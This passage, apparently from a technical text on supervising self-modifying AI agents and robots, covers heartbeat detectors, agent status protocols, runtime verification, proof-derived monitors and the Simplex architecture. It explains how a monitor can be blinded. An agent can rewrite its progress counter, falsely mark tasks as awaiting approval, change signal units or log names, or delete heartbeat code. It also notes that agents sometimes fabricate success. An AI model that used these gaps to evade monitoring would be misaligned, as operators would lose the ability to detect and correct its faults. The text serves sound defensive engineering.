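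Replacing a suspected agent often violates this. If a monitor starts a second coding agent because the first has gone silent, and the first then resumes, both agents end up editing the same files. Chandra and Toueg mention an earlier system, Isis, that avoided such conflicts by forcing any wrongly suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion correct after the fact. A monitor can do the equivalent for a coding agent by revoking its access to the files before starting the replacement.

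### The detection time of a heartbeat monitor

A robot, like most other applications, needs more than a guarantee that an alarm will come eventually. In *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (2000; journal version 2002), Chen, Toueg and Aguilera point out that a detector can report a crash an hour late and still meet an "eventual" requirement. They designed a detector whose delay can be calculated.

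The agent sends numbered heartbeats every η seconds. The monitor knows when each one is due to leave and allows a further δ seconds for it to arrive. If heartbeat number i leaves at time σᵢ, its deadline, called a freshness point, is

τᵢ = σᵢ + δ

From τᵢ until the next freshness point, the monitor counts the agent as alive only if heartbeat i or a later one has arrived.

The worst moment for a crash is immediately after the agent sends a heartbeat. The next heartbeat was due η seconds later, and its freshness point comes δ seconds after that. Since the agent never sends it, or any later one, the alarm starts at that point at the latest and stays on:

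detection time ≤ η + δ

With η = 1 s and δ = 2 s, the alarm comes within 3 s of the crash. In 3 s, a robot whose motors continue with the last command travels 4.5 m. The robot in the earlier examples had only 600 ms to reach a safe state, so it still needs its own watchdog timer to apply the brakes. The remote monitor can stop assigning goods to the robot and call a technician.

Many systems use a simpler method and restart a countdown whenever a heartbeat arrives. Chen and colleagues identify two faults in it. A heartbeat that arrives unusually fast starts the next countdown early, which makes a false alarm on the following heartbeat more likely. And if the last heartbeat before a crash spends 20 s in a congested network, the countdown starts 20 s late. The detection time therefore depends on the longest message delay, which may be orders of magnitude longer than the average. Freshness points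 remove both faults because they depend on when the agent is due to send each heartbeat. This requires the agent and the monitor to have synchronized clocks, but Chen and colleagues also present a version that doesn't.

#### Fewer false alarms or faster ones

A larger δ gives late heartbeats more time to arrive but delays every real alarm. Suppose the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random and delivers the rest within half a second. With η = 1 s and δ = 2 s, two heartbeats have had time to arrive by each freshness point. A false alarm occurs only if the network loses both, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. There are 86,400 freshness points in a day, so the monitor would raise about nine false alarms a day.

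| Allowance δ, with η = 1 s | Longest detection time | Distance the robot travels | Heartbeats that must be lost in a row | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 s | 3 m | 1 | About 855 a day |
| 2 s | 3 s | 4.5 m | 2 | 8 or 9 a day |
| 3 s | 4 s | 6 m | 3 | 1 in 12 days |

Sending heartbeats more often also helps. With η = 0.5 s and δ = 2.5 s, the longest detection time is still 3 s, but a false alarm now requires five losses in a row. If losses were independent, this would happen less than once in a century. It would happen much more often in a warehouse, where radio losses come in clusters. A robot that spends 3 s behind a metal rack loses every heartbeat it sends there, and either setting then raises an alarm.

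Whether eight false alarms a day matter depends on what the monitor does in response. Chen and colleagues measure accuracy by the time between mistakes and how long each mistake lasts. In the example with δ = 2 s, mistakes come about 2.8 hours apart. If the next heartbeat takes 50 ms to arrive, each mistake lasts that long, and the monitor is correct 99.9995% of the time. A monitor that resets the robot as soon as an alarm is raised would still reset it unnecessarily eight or nine times a day. Among detectors with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time, Chen and colleagues' detector has the highest probability of being correct at a random moment.

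A reconfiguration can invalidate η without changing the monitor. Suppose the robot's controller sends a heartbeat every 20 cycles, which is once a second at 50 ms per cycle. If the agent then deepens its planning so that each cycle takes 180 ms, the heartbeats come every 3.6 s. The first misses its freshness point at 3 s, arrives at 3.6 s and clears the alarm for 0.4 s. Every later heartbeat arrives too late to clear the alarm, which stays on although the robot is driving normally. The designer can avoid this by having a fixed timer request the heartbeat once a second, as long as the main program still has to answer the request. Otherwise, the heartbeat would show only that the timer was running, as with the watchdog signals sent from an interrupt routine.

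When an agent restarts to load a change, its heartbeats stop and then resume, and the alarm clears. But no detector can tell whether a process that has crashed and recovered will stay up, even in a perfectly synchronous system, because that would require predicting the future (Aguilera et al., 2000). The monitor can instead count restarts and keep the alarm on after, say, the third in ten minutes.

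### Detectors that adapt to recent gaps

Engineers who don't know a suitable δ in advance can let the monitor estimate one. Chandra and Toueg outline a simple method in which the monitor lengthens its timeout for an agent whenever that agent's heartbeat arrives after a false alarm. False alarms then become rare in many practical systems, but their outline includes no step for shortening the timeout again. If an agent's reloads get longer with each new version, a 2 s timeout that grows by 1 s per false alarm reaches 12 s after ten false alarms, and a real crash then takes 10 s longer to detect.

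In 2004, Naohiro Hayashibara and colleagues proposed a finer method, the φ accrual failure detector. Instead of a verdict of "alive" or "crashed", it gives a level of suspicion that rises as the silence continues. The monitor records the gaps between recent heartbeats, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates

φ = −log₁₀ P

where P is the probability that the next heartbeat will come still later than now. If P is 10%, φ is 1, and if P is 0.1%, φ is 3. Each further point means that the continuing silence has become ten times less likely under the fitted distribution.

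Suppose the robot's heartbeats have arrived 1 s apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 s, and the monitor fits a normal distribution. After 1.13 s of silence, φ reaches 1. It reaches 3 after 1.31 s and 8 after 1.56 s. Different users can choose different thresholds. The dispatching computer might stop assigning goods to the robot at 3 and call a technician only at 8.

These numbers hold only while the next gap resembles the recent ones. If the agent switches to deep planning, the next heartbeat comes after 3.6 s. φ passes 8 about two seconds before that heartbeat arrives and has climbed to about 149 by the time it does. Because the distribution was fitted to the old configuration, it gave a probability of 1 in 10¹⁴⁹ to a delay that a healthy agent was bound to produce after the switch.

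The monitor then adapts, but not smoothly. If it keeps the last 100 gaps and uses a threshold of 8, the first three long gaps each cause a false alarm. After that, the distribution is usually wide enough that long gaps no longer cause alarms. But mixing short and long gaps makes the spread very large, so when about 60 of the 100 gaps are long, the monitor needs almost 10 s of silence to reach the threshold. A crash three or four minutes after the reconfiguration would therefore take far longer to detect than one before it. Once all the old gaps have dropped out, detection takes about 4.2 s.

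A gradual slowdown raises no alarm. If each gap is 10 ms longer than the last, the gaps grow from 1 s to 10 s in about 80 minutes. The average of the last 100 gaps stays only half a second below the current gap, and φ typically reaches about 1.3 before the next heartbeat arrives. An agent whose memory fills up a little with every task, or that makes many small edits that each slow it down a little, could keep slowing this way until it was useless.

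The designer can keep the adaptive estimate and catch gradual slowdown by adding a fixed ceiling on the gap, taken from the conditions on the time limit in the previous section. For sudden changes, the component that installs a new configuration can signal the monitor to discard its old gaps and use only the ceiling until it has collected new ones. An adaptive detector only loosely fits the definition of a non-learned monitor. People set its formula and threshold, but the agent's behaviour continually moves the point at which it reacts, so only the ceiling keeps its original meaning after a reconfiguration.

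### Running and making progress

Even a perfect heartbeat detector establishes only that something is still sending heartbeats, and a stalled agent can send them for hours. (The formal sense of liveness, that something good eventually happens, is a subject of the next section.)

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for language-model agents, separates the two questions. It describes a common format in which agents report their condition to a status server. It is a first draft from October 2026, and no standards body has approved it. Each agent registers with a heartbeat interval between 1 and 300 s, and any message it sends about itself counts as a heartbeat. The server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a heartbeat, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some variation in delay. In the proposal's example, a web-browsing agent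 with an interval of 10 s sends its last message at 17:01:39, and the server marks it as unreachable at 17:02:04.

Letting the agent declare its own interval raises the same problem as letting a program set its own watchdog limit. If the agent declares an interval of 300 s, the server waits 12.5 minutes before marking it as unreachable. The server can also miss fast restarts. An agent with a 10 s interval that crashes and registers again every 20 s is never silent for the full 25 s, so the server never marks it as unreachable.

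An agent can include a progress number in its heartbeats so that the server can detect stalling. The agent must raise this number after every finished step, whether it has called a model, used a tool or sent a message. It also declares a stall limit in seconds. If the number has not risen for that long while at least one task is marked "working" or "retrying", the server marks the agent as stalled. The first heartbeat with a higher number clears the mark. The draft recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop, because a separate thread running in parallel can keep reporting good health while the main loop is blocked.

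The draft does not count a task as stalled while it is waiting in a queue or waiting for a person's input, approval, or another agent's result. This prevents false alarms when, for example, a reviewer is away. However, two agents that have each delegated a task to the other can wait forever without either counting as stalled. A maximum duration can prevent this. The agent may declare one when it starts a task, and the server may then mark the task as timed out if it is unfinished when the time is up, even if it is waiting.

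Like a watchdog's time limit, the stall limit must be longer than the agent's longest healthy step, such as a twenty-minute compilation. Gosmar and colleagues recommend separate limits for each agent and, where useful, each type of task. An agent that switches to a slower model or reorganizes its work into fewer, larger steps needs a new limit, even though its heartbeats arrive as before.

#### What a self-reported counter cannot prove

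The progress number counts all completed steps, including any that achieve nothing. An agent that calls the same broken tool every five seconds and gets the same error each time can raise its number by 12 a minute. Each file read would also have counted as a step in the earlier case of the model that read file after file and wrote nothing.

The draft keeps one progress counter for the whole agent, which hides some stalls. If one of four open tasks is stuck, the other three keep raising the counter. A time limit for each task would reveal the stuck one, but only after the longest time a healthy task might need.

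Reconfiguration adds another weakness because the agent can rewrite the code that increments its progress counter. A rewrite might move the increment into the routine that sends the heartbeat, and the counter would then rise every 10 s whatever the agent was doing. A faulty edit could also leave a task marked as "awaiting approval" when nobody had been asked for approval, which would exempt the task from the stall check. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats and false reports indefinitely, and that no liveness mechanism alone can reveal this.

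A count taken outside the agent is harder to falsify. The gateway through which a coding agent calls its tools can count the calls, and a scanner at the packing station can count the boxes that the robot delivers. The scanner's count is also a closer measure of what the operator wants, but it doesn't establish that the robot brought the right boxes. Checking that requires inspecting the results themselves (see "Outcome checks on agents that rewrite their own programs").

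### Faults that users notice before the health check does

In 2017, Huang and colleagues described a pattern in large cloud systems that they called gray failure, in which users of a component experience a fault while the system's own failure detector reports the component as healthy. The detector misses the fault because its checks and the users' requests take different paths. For example, a health check might send a tiny request every ten seconds, while users send large requests that need a disk the check never uses.

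Kubernetes, the most common software for running programs on clusters of servers, offers two checks of this kind, both with yes-or-no results. A liveness probe detects an unresponsive container (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) and restarts it, and a readiness probe takes an unhealthy container out of service (Steinder and Franke, 2026, *Towards an Agent Operating System*). A web service normally returns the status code 200 when it handles a request, even if the answer is wrong, so a probe cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one. Steinder and Franke note that an agent's planning can fail while the code is still 200. They also argue that older platforms assume a program reports its status truthfully, but that agents sometimes fabricate success.

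The readiness probe is still useful during a planned reconfiguration. While an agent loads a new model, it can pass the liveness probe and fail the readiness probe, so the cluster sends it no new work but doesn't restart it. The part of the program that answers the liveness probe will keep answering even if the load hangs, so the load needs its own deadline, as the robot's background reload did.

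A monitor can narrow the gap by collecting evidence from those who depend on the agent. In the Agent Status Protocol, another agent whose calls to it keep timing out can report this to the server, which shows the complaint alongside the agent's own claim to be healthy. This is cautious, since the caller or the network may be at fault, but whoever reads the display has to judge whether the agent is healthy. Gosmar and colleagues have not yet decided whether several independent complaints should change an agent's recorded health, or how many it would take.

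An agent can also keep working after its heartbeat stops. For example, it might delete its own heartbeat code while tidying up its program. The draft allows the server to send one request to a web address the agent has registered for this purpose. If the agent responds, the server keeps it marked as unreachable but records that the probe succeeded, which points to a fault in the reporting. An operator can then repair the heartbeat without stopping the agent's work.

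### Fifty-one hours without images

A biology laboratory learned the value of an outside heartbeat when it lost data. In *Big Brains, Tiny Board*, Sadler, Graham and Worley (2026) describe Pupavision, a small computer with a camera that they built to photograph fruit flies in an incubator every ten minutes. The same computer runs the program that operates a coding agent, while the agent's language model runs in the cloud. The agent can inspect images and logs, edit software, change the configuration and repair faults.

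In an early version, a simple, unsupervised loop took pictures from the camera's live-stream service. The service was stopped during unrelated work on a dashboard, which stopped the pictures too. Nothing restarted them, and nobody noticed for 51 hours. At one picture every ten minutes, about 306 images were lost. Having an agent on the computer did not prevent this, and a disconnected agent cannot report that it is disconnected.

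The team then made three changes. It turned the capture program into a separate service that restarts automatically after a crash and can take pictures without the agent or the internet. It added a check for stalled recording. It also set up a separate service that messages the researcher's phone when the capture program stops sending regular check-ins. Because these check-ins come from the capture program itself, their absence can reveal a failure there even when the computer is still running.

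In a later 26-day run, the instrument stored about 3,580 images, roughly 96% of the number expected at one every ten minutes. Capture continued during the 11 days when the agent was logged out, which supports the decision to make capture independent of the agent. The run is weaker evidence for the heartbeat, since Sadler and colleagues report no later outage that the heartbeat caught, and they had only this pilot in one laboratory. They also warn that an agent able to repair the instrument can interrupt it. They recommend giving the agent a narrow set of maintenance commands and keeping the original images where it cannot change them.

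### The other meaning of "heartbeat"

Pupavision also has a "heartbeat prompt", a daily message in which the system instructs the agent to check the disk space, the age of the newest image and any failed services. Unlike the heartbeats discussed so far, this message goes to the agent rather than coming from it.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng et al., 2026) uses "heartbeat" in this second sense throughout. CORAL is a framework in which several language-model agents search for better solutions to a problem over many hours. One heartbeat reminds an agent to take notes as it works, another to organize those notes after a fixed number of attempts, and a third to reconsider its approach when its score has not improved for several rounds.

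The third resembles a stall limit because it responds to a lack of measured progress. But it only gives the stalled agent more text to read, which does nothing if the agent has crashed. The agents can also create their own heartbeats. CORAL manages agent health separately from these heartbeats, so a designer who sees "heartbeat" in a framework's feature list should check which way the message travels and whether anything happens when it doesn't arrive.

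## What a monitor can decide from a run, and what must be proved beforehand

All the timers and heartbeat monitors described so far use deadlines, even where the operator only cares that the agent eventually finishes. They do so because a monitor observes only the part of a run that has already happened, and no finite part of a run can break a requirement to finish that sets no deadline.

### Requirements that a finite run can break

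*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run as an infinite sequence of program states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

A safety property P requires that something bad never happens. If a run σ is not in P, it must have a finite beginning σᵢ that no continuation β can repair:

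σ ∉ P ⇒ for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite β

"The robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s" is a safety property. If the robot reaches 1.6 m/s, it has broken the rule at an identifiable moment, and driving slowly afterwards doesn't undo the violation.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite run α must have at least one continuation that satisfies it:

for every finite α, αβ ∈ P for some infinite β

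Alpern and Schneider give guaranteed service as an example, meaning that every request is eventually satisfied. Even if a request has waited for a year, it could still be satisfied in the next second, so no finite run violates the property.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose the robot must keep its gripper closed until it reaches the packing station, and must eventually get there. A monitor can detect the gripper opening too early, but can never establish that the robot will not arrive.

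Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part, S, contains every run whose finite beginnings can all be extended to runs in P. The liveness part, L, contains the runs in P and all the runs outside S. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite run has a continuation in L. If none of its continuations are in P, they are all outside S and therefore in L. A monitor that looks for violations can therefore enforce only S.

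### True, false or undecided

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a monitor three possible verdicts on the run so far:

- False, if no continuation can satisfy the rule.
- True, if every continuation satisfies it.
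- Undecided in all other cases.

Suppose the robot's motors must stay off until its brake test has passed. If the motors start first, the verdict is false. If the brakes pass the test first, the verdict is true whatever the robot does later, so the monitor can stop checking this rule. Until one of these happens, the verdict is undecided. With only two verdicts, a monitor would have to treat an unfinished run as either a success or a failure.

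A monitor can never decide from a finite run whether the rule "every request is eventually answered" holds. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) show this in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* by considering two continuations of an arbitrary finite run. The rule is broken if only requests follow forever, and satisfied if only answers do. Both continuations are always possible, so a monitor for this rule is useless.

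A monitor can confirm some liveness properties, although it can never refute them. For example, it can confirm "the robot eventually reaches the charging station" as soon as the robot arrives.

Rules that nobody can monitor are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues tried to generate monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a collection of specifications used in real projects. 43 of the monitors had a single state and always returned "undecided". The collection was not written for runtime monitoring, so the share might be lower among rules written for it. Still, it is worth checking whether a rule can be monitored before relying on a monitor for it.

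A rule can also become undecidable partway through a run. Suppose a robot must either dock in its second step or keep returning to the charger forever. If it docks in the second step, the monitor reports "true". If it does something else, no later event can settle whether the rule holds, because any finite number of visits to the charger leaves open whether the visits will continue.

Bauer and colleagues call a beginning of this kind "ugly" and count a rule as monitorable only if it has none. Amjad and colleagues compare this definition with a weaker one, which requires only one beginning that settles whether the rule is met or broken. The docking rule meets only the weaker definition. A designer should want the stricter one for an agent that runs for months, because a monitor for the docking rule can become useless after two steps and still appear to be working.

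### The five-second rule as a state machine

A practical liveness check is a safety property with a deadline, such as "every request is answered within 5 s". Once a request has waited longer than 5 s, no later answer can satisfy the property, so the monitor can give the verdict "false".

The monitor needs its own clock signal to detect the violation. If it ran only when a message arrived, a robot that sent no messages would never trigger the check.

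Suppose the dispatching computer sends requests to the warehouse robot one at a time, and the monitor's clock ticks once a second. The monitor can then be a machine with eight states: idle, six waiting states that count from 0 to 5 ticks since the request, and violated. An answer returns it from waiting to idle, and the sixth tick moves it to the violated state, which it never leaves.

| Time | Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
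|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | Request A | Waiting, 0 ticks | Undecided |
| 1.0 and 2.0 s | Two ticks | Waiting, 2 ticks | Undecided |
| 2.4 s | Answer to A | Idle | Undecided |
| 20.3 s | Request B | Waiting, 0 ticks | Undecided |
| 21.0 to 25.0 s | Five ticks | Waiting, 5 ticks | Undecided |
| 26.0 s | Sixth tick | Violated | False |
| 26.4 s | Answer to B | Violated | False |

A later request could always go unanswered, so the verdict is never "true" and the monitor can't certify the robot, however long the robot behaves well.

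The machine also accepts some answers that are slightly late. The fifth tick comes 4 to 5 s after the request, so an alarm at that point could be false. The machine therefore waits for the sixth tick, which comes after 5 to 6 s, and an answer that arrives after 5.5 s passes if it comes before that tick. Ticks every 100 ms would reduce the error to 100 ms but increase the number of states to 53.

If several requests can be open at once, the monitor needs a separate count for each. A single count that restarted with every new request would miss an old request while new ones kept arriving less than 5 s apart.

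For rules written in LTL, Bauer and colleagues build such machines automatically from two automata, one for the rule and one for its negation, that run on the same events. If the first can no longer accept any continuation, the verdict is false, and if the second can't, the verdict is true. The combined machine reaches its verdict at the earliest possible event. In the worst case its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for the 54 monitorable formulas in the collection, the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length. A more complicated construction handles rules with time limits.

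*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends the method to systems whose parts run in parallel. The verdict then doesn't depend on the order in which the monitor receives independent events, such as reports from two robots in different aisles.

Like a watchdog's time limit, the 5 s deadline is an assumption about the agent. If the robot switches to a larger planning model and takes 7 s to answer, the monitor returns "false", even though the robot may still answer every request. The delay is a real failure if a conveyor belt drops the goods after 5 s, but the verdict is a false alarm if engineers chose 5 s only because the old model never took longer than 3 s.

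### Why nobody can check every edit in advance

It would be better to examine each edit before the agent uses it and accept only edits that can never break a rule. Rice's theorem (1953) limits how far this is possible. It covers properties that depend only on what output a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

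No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever commands a speed above 1.5 m/s. Suppose one could. Take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q, ignores its output, and then commands 3 m/s. The new program breaks the speed rule if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

The theorem has a narrower scope than people sometimes assume:

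- It concerns behaviour, so a checker can still decide questions about a program's text, such as whether an edit touches a certain file.
- It rules out one method that works for all programs. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, or about a restricted class such as programs without unbounded loops.
- It assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but even 1 kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits.
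- It doesn't prevent a checker from rejecting every edit that it cannot prove safe. Such a checker never accepts a bad edit, but it also rejects some good ones.

The last option is probably the most useful for a self-modifying agent, as long as the agent can work within a restricted language. For a neural network of fixed size, the main difficulties are the enormous number of possible inputs and the lack of a precise description of the right output. Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle, because such a network always finishes its calculation.

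A monitor avoids this problem because it only classifies one run. Bauer and colleagues contrast this with model checking, which examines all possible runs of a system and needs a precise model of it. Checking one run is usually far easier, and it works even when nobody can inspect the system's internals. The monitor for the five-second rule takes the same few steps per event whether the robot's planner has a thousand weights or a billion.

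The monitor can't establish anything about runs that haven't happened. If an edit to the robot's configuration contains a fault that appears only in a crowded aisle, the monitor will detect it only when the robot is already among other robots.

In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini (2012) also argues for combining checks before and during the run, since designers cannot know every event a learning agent will encounter. Costantini treats a self-modifying agent as a sequence of programs P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, in which each event may transform one program into the next. Rules with explicit time intervals apply across the sequence, and the agent checks them at a set frequency. This model suits reconfiguration, but because the agent checks and repairs itself, a faulty transformation could also damage the check.

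### Deriving the monitor from a proof

The absence of an alarm is good evidence of safety only if four conditions hold. Satisfying the rule must guarantee the outcome the operator wants, and the monitor must implement the rule correctly. The signals it reads must still mean what they meant when engineers wrote the rule. The monitor must also run often enough that nothing dangerous can happen between checks.

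Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors from a mathematical proof. They first prove that a model of the controller and its physical surroundings is safe. A theorem prover then computes the conditions a real run must meet for the proof to apply to it.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the amount of water in litres, m the tank's capacity, f the net inflow in litres per second, and ε the longest time between two control decisions. The controller may choose any flow that satisfies

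−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The upper limit is safe because at most f × ε litres can flow in before the next decision, and f × ε is no more than the free space, m − x. Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9.6 litres and the controller decides at least every 0.5 s. It may then choose an inflow of up to 0.8 litres per second, which would just fill the tank in 0.5 s.

Mitsch and Platzer check the controller's choice before the valves act on it, along with two other conditions. A monitor that checked whether the water level stays between 0 and m would detect an overflow only after it had happened.

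**The controller monitor** checks whether the chosen flow is within the range above. If the controller outputs a command for 0.9 litres per second in the example, the monitor rejects it, and the system uses a fallback action covered by the proof instead. Even a poor choice by the learned part of the system cannot cause an overflow if it is within the permitted range.

**The model monitor** checks whether the physical world still behaves as the proof assumed. After t seconds, the new level should be the old level plus f × t, with some tolerance for effects that the model leaves out, and t should be at most ε. If the tank contained 9.0 litres and the controller chose 0.4 litres per second for 0.5 s, the tank should now contain 9.2 litres. If the sensor reports 9.5 litres, a valve may be stuck or the sensor may be faulty, and in either case the proof no longer covers this run. If such alarms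 are frequent, engineers need a better model.

The prediction monitor allows for deviations that haven't happened yet. If the real inflow can be up to 0.1 litres per second higher than the chosen one, the controller may choose at most 0.7 litres per second at 9.6 litres, because 0.8 could cause an overflow before the next check. This works only if the deviation has a known limit. Without one, the other checks can still detect a departure from the model, but they can't guarantee an alarm before harm occurs.

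The theorem prover derives the monitor's conditions in advance as an arithmetic formula, so the running monitor only has to insert measured values. This also avoids errors that are easy to make when writing the conditions by hand. For example, the correct condition on the model's stopwatch is 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, because the model resets the stopwatch to zero after each decision and then lets it run. An engineer might see the reset and wrongly have the monitor check for t = 0.

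Even when a formula is correct, the machine instructions that implement it may still be wrong. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this risk by producing verified executable programs from verified models. It uses three theorem provers and checks one of them with another, to reduce the amount of software that people must trust without proof. It also tests the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robotics hardware.

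The proof also depends on how often the monitor runs. Suppose an agent reconfigures itself to decide once a second, while the formula still uses ε = 0.5 s. At 9.6 litres the controller monitor accepts an inflow of 0.8 litres per second, and one second later the tank has overflowed by 0.4 litres. The model monitor would detect that t exceeds ε, but if it runs in the same loop as the controller, it does so only after the overflow. It is safer to run the monitor on a separate timer that triggers the fallback when no decision has arrived after 0.5 s, with ε chosen to include the time the valves need to close.

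### The same monitors around a learning agent

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) apply these monitors to an agent that learns by trial and error. Before each action, the system checks whether the last step matched the model. If it did, the agent may choose only among actions the controller monitor accepts. The proof usually permits several safe actions, so the agent can still learn which works best.

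Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent remains safe during and after learning, as long as the model monitor never fails. The proof holds for any learning algorithm because it constrains the agent's actions and makes no assumption about how the agent chooses them. It therefore still holds however often an agent changes its own weights, provided that the agent cannot alter the component that filters its actions.

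Other reconfigurations do affect the proof. If the agent gains a new kind of action, such as driving backwards, the model doesn't describe what that action does. Fulton and Platzer also assume that the agent observes the complete state of its surroundings, but a warehouse robot with a blocked camera can't. The monitor must also always permit at least one action, because otherwise the agent has no safe way to continue.

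When reality departs from the model, Mitsch and Platzer's method switches to a fail-safe action, while Fulton and Platzer's lets the agent try any action, including unverified ones, because a wrong model gives no good reason to trust the verified actions. In preliminary experiments with a simple cruise control for cars, Fulton and Platzer rewarded the agent for returning to conditions that the model describes, and it entered fewer unsafe states.

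This argument is reasonable when no action is known to be safe, but it removes the restriction just when the agent is in unfamiliar conditions. For a robot that can simply stop, the fail-safe action seems the better choice. (The next section covers the conditions from which a backup controller can still recover.)

### Which rule applies during a change

A reconfiguration may legitimately require a new rule. Deep planning, for example, needs a limit of 250 ms between motor commands instead of 100 ms. If the monitor changes its rule too early or too late, it raises false alarms or misses real failures.

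*Using temporal logic to specify adaptive program semantics* (Zhang and Cheng, 2006) extends LTL with an operator for this purpose. In a specification, the old rule applies until the program reaches a safe point, a transition condition must hold at the moment of the change, and the new rule applies from then on. For the robot, the transition condition could be that the wheels are still and no request is open.

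Suppose the robot receives a request at 20.3 s and changes its configuration at 22 s. If a fresh copy of the five-second monitor starts then, it starts in the idle state with no record of the request, so the robot can lose the request during the change without causing an alarm. The designer must either wait until no request is open before starting the new copy or transfer the old monitor's state to it.

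Waiting could take forever if new requests keep arriving. Zhang and Cheng describe a guided form of adaptation, in which the program runs under restrictions after a change is requested. If the robot accepts no new requests during this phase and answers every open one within 5 s, none remain after 5 s. They also describe an overlapping form, in which the new behaviour begins before the old one has ended. For example, the old controller might finish a delivery while the new one already accepts requests. The monitor then needs both rules at once and a way to tell which rule applies to each event.

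A monitor can check the transition condition on a finite run because it can identify the bad event, which is a configuration change while the wheels are turning. But "the robot eventually reaches a safe point" is a liveness property, so it needs a deadline. Without one, a robot could stay in the restricted phase and refuse work indefinitely.

*Model checking of adaptive programs with mode-extended linear temporal logic* sorts the properties of adaptive programs into local, adaptation and global ones. For the robot, a local rule would be the 100 ms limit in shallow planning, an adaptation rule would be that the wheels are still during the change, and a global rule would be the speed cap. Local rules, like the supervision modes of a car's watchdog manager, don't cover a configuration that the agent invents in service. Someone other than the agent should write the new rule. The designer can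 require the new configuration to meet the old local rules, or let it run under the global rules alone until a person has reviewed it.

### When the same number means something else

An agent can also invalidate a rule by changing the meaning of its signals. Suppose a robot reports its speed in centimetres per second, and the monitor raises an alarm above 150. The agent then rewrites its reporting code to use metres per second, perhaps because the rest of its program does. If a later fault makes the robot drive at 3 m/s, twice the permitted speed, the monitor compares the reported 3 with 150 and raises no alarm.

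The opposite change would cause no lasting harm. If the robot had reported its speed in metres per second, with a limit of 1.5, and then switched to centimetres per second, it would report 100 at an ordinary walking pace and the monitor would raise an alarm at once. Engineers are therefore likely to discover this mistake during testing, but they may never notice the dangerous change in the other direction.

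Changes to the log format have the same effect. The five-second monitor starts counting when it receives a "request" event. If the agent renames this event to "job" in its log, the count never starts and the verdict stays "undecided", as it would if the robot were healthy and no requests arrived. (Checks that never give a verdict come up again under "Outcome checks on agents that rewrite their own programs".) A second rule that expects at least one request per hour during working time would reveal the change.

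Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that the interface between a learned component and the rest of a system should define the output format, units, coordinate systems, how long a value is valid, and how to treat unknown observations. They recommend versioning these definitions together with the model. A monitor could then reject messages whose version it doesn't recognize. But an agent that writes the version number itself can change a unit without changing the number, so the component that installs the configuration should assign the number and test the signals against known values.

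A ModelPlex-style model monitor catches some of these changes. At 3 m/s, the robot moves 15 cm in 50 ms. If it reports its speed as "3" and the monitor interprets this as centimetres per second, the monitor calculates that the robot should have moved only 0.15 cm. A position sensor that still reports in centimetres would reveal the difference after one cycle.

The check doesn't detect the error if the agent converts both signals. The position then increases by 0.15 and the speed is 3, which is consistent with the model in any unit of length, so the model monitor accepts the step. The speed limit of 150 is still wrong by a factor of 100. To detect the error, the monitor needs at least one measurement that doesn't pass through the agent's code, such as a pulse counter on the wheel.

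## Output limits with a backup controller

A robot at full speed keeps rolling after a monitor rejects a motor command, so an output limit needs a backup controller to supply a replacement command. It also needs a rule that switches control to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm, which may be well before anything visibly goes wrong.

The standard design for limiting outputs with a backup controller is the Simplex architecture. A learned controller proposes commands, and a decision module determines whether that controller or the backup drives the motors. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify.

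### A design for changing software in a running plant

Simplex was designed to let people upgrade control software without stopping the machine, long before agents changed themselves. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager refused a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant. The technician who wrote the control programs had left the company, and the last attempt to modify them had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

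Factories could already protect against broken hardware by running copies of a program on several computers and following the majority. Sha and colleagues point out that this doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority always outvotes them, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system. Simplex instead lets two controllers behave differently as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an airliner's oxygen mask, which is a poor substitute for a pressurized cabin but keeps the passengers alive.

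The backup controller sits in a safety unit between the new software and the devices, so the new software can't reach the motors directly. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced a pole on a moving cart while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted bugs of their choice. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

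For the safety unit, an agent's reconfiguration is another upgrade of unknown quality. The main difference is that these upgrades may come every hour, with no engineer watching.

### Safe states and recoverable states

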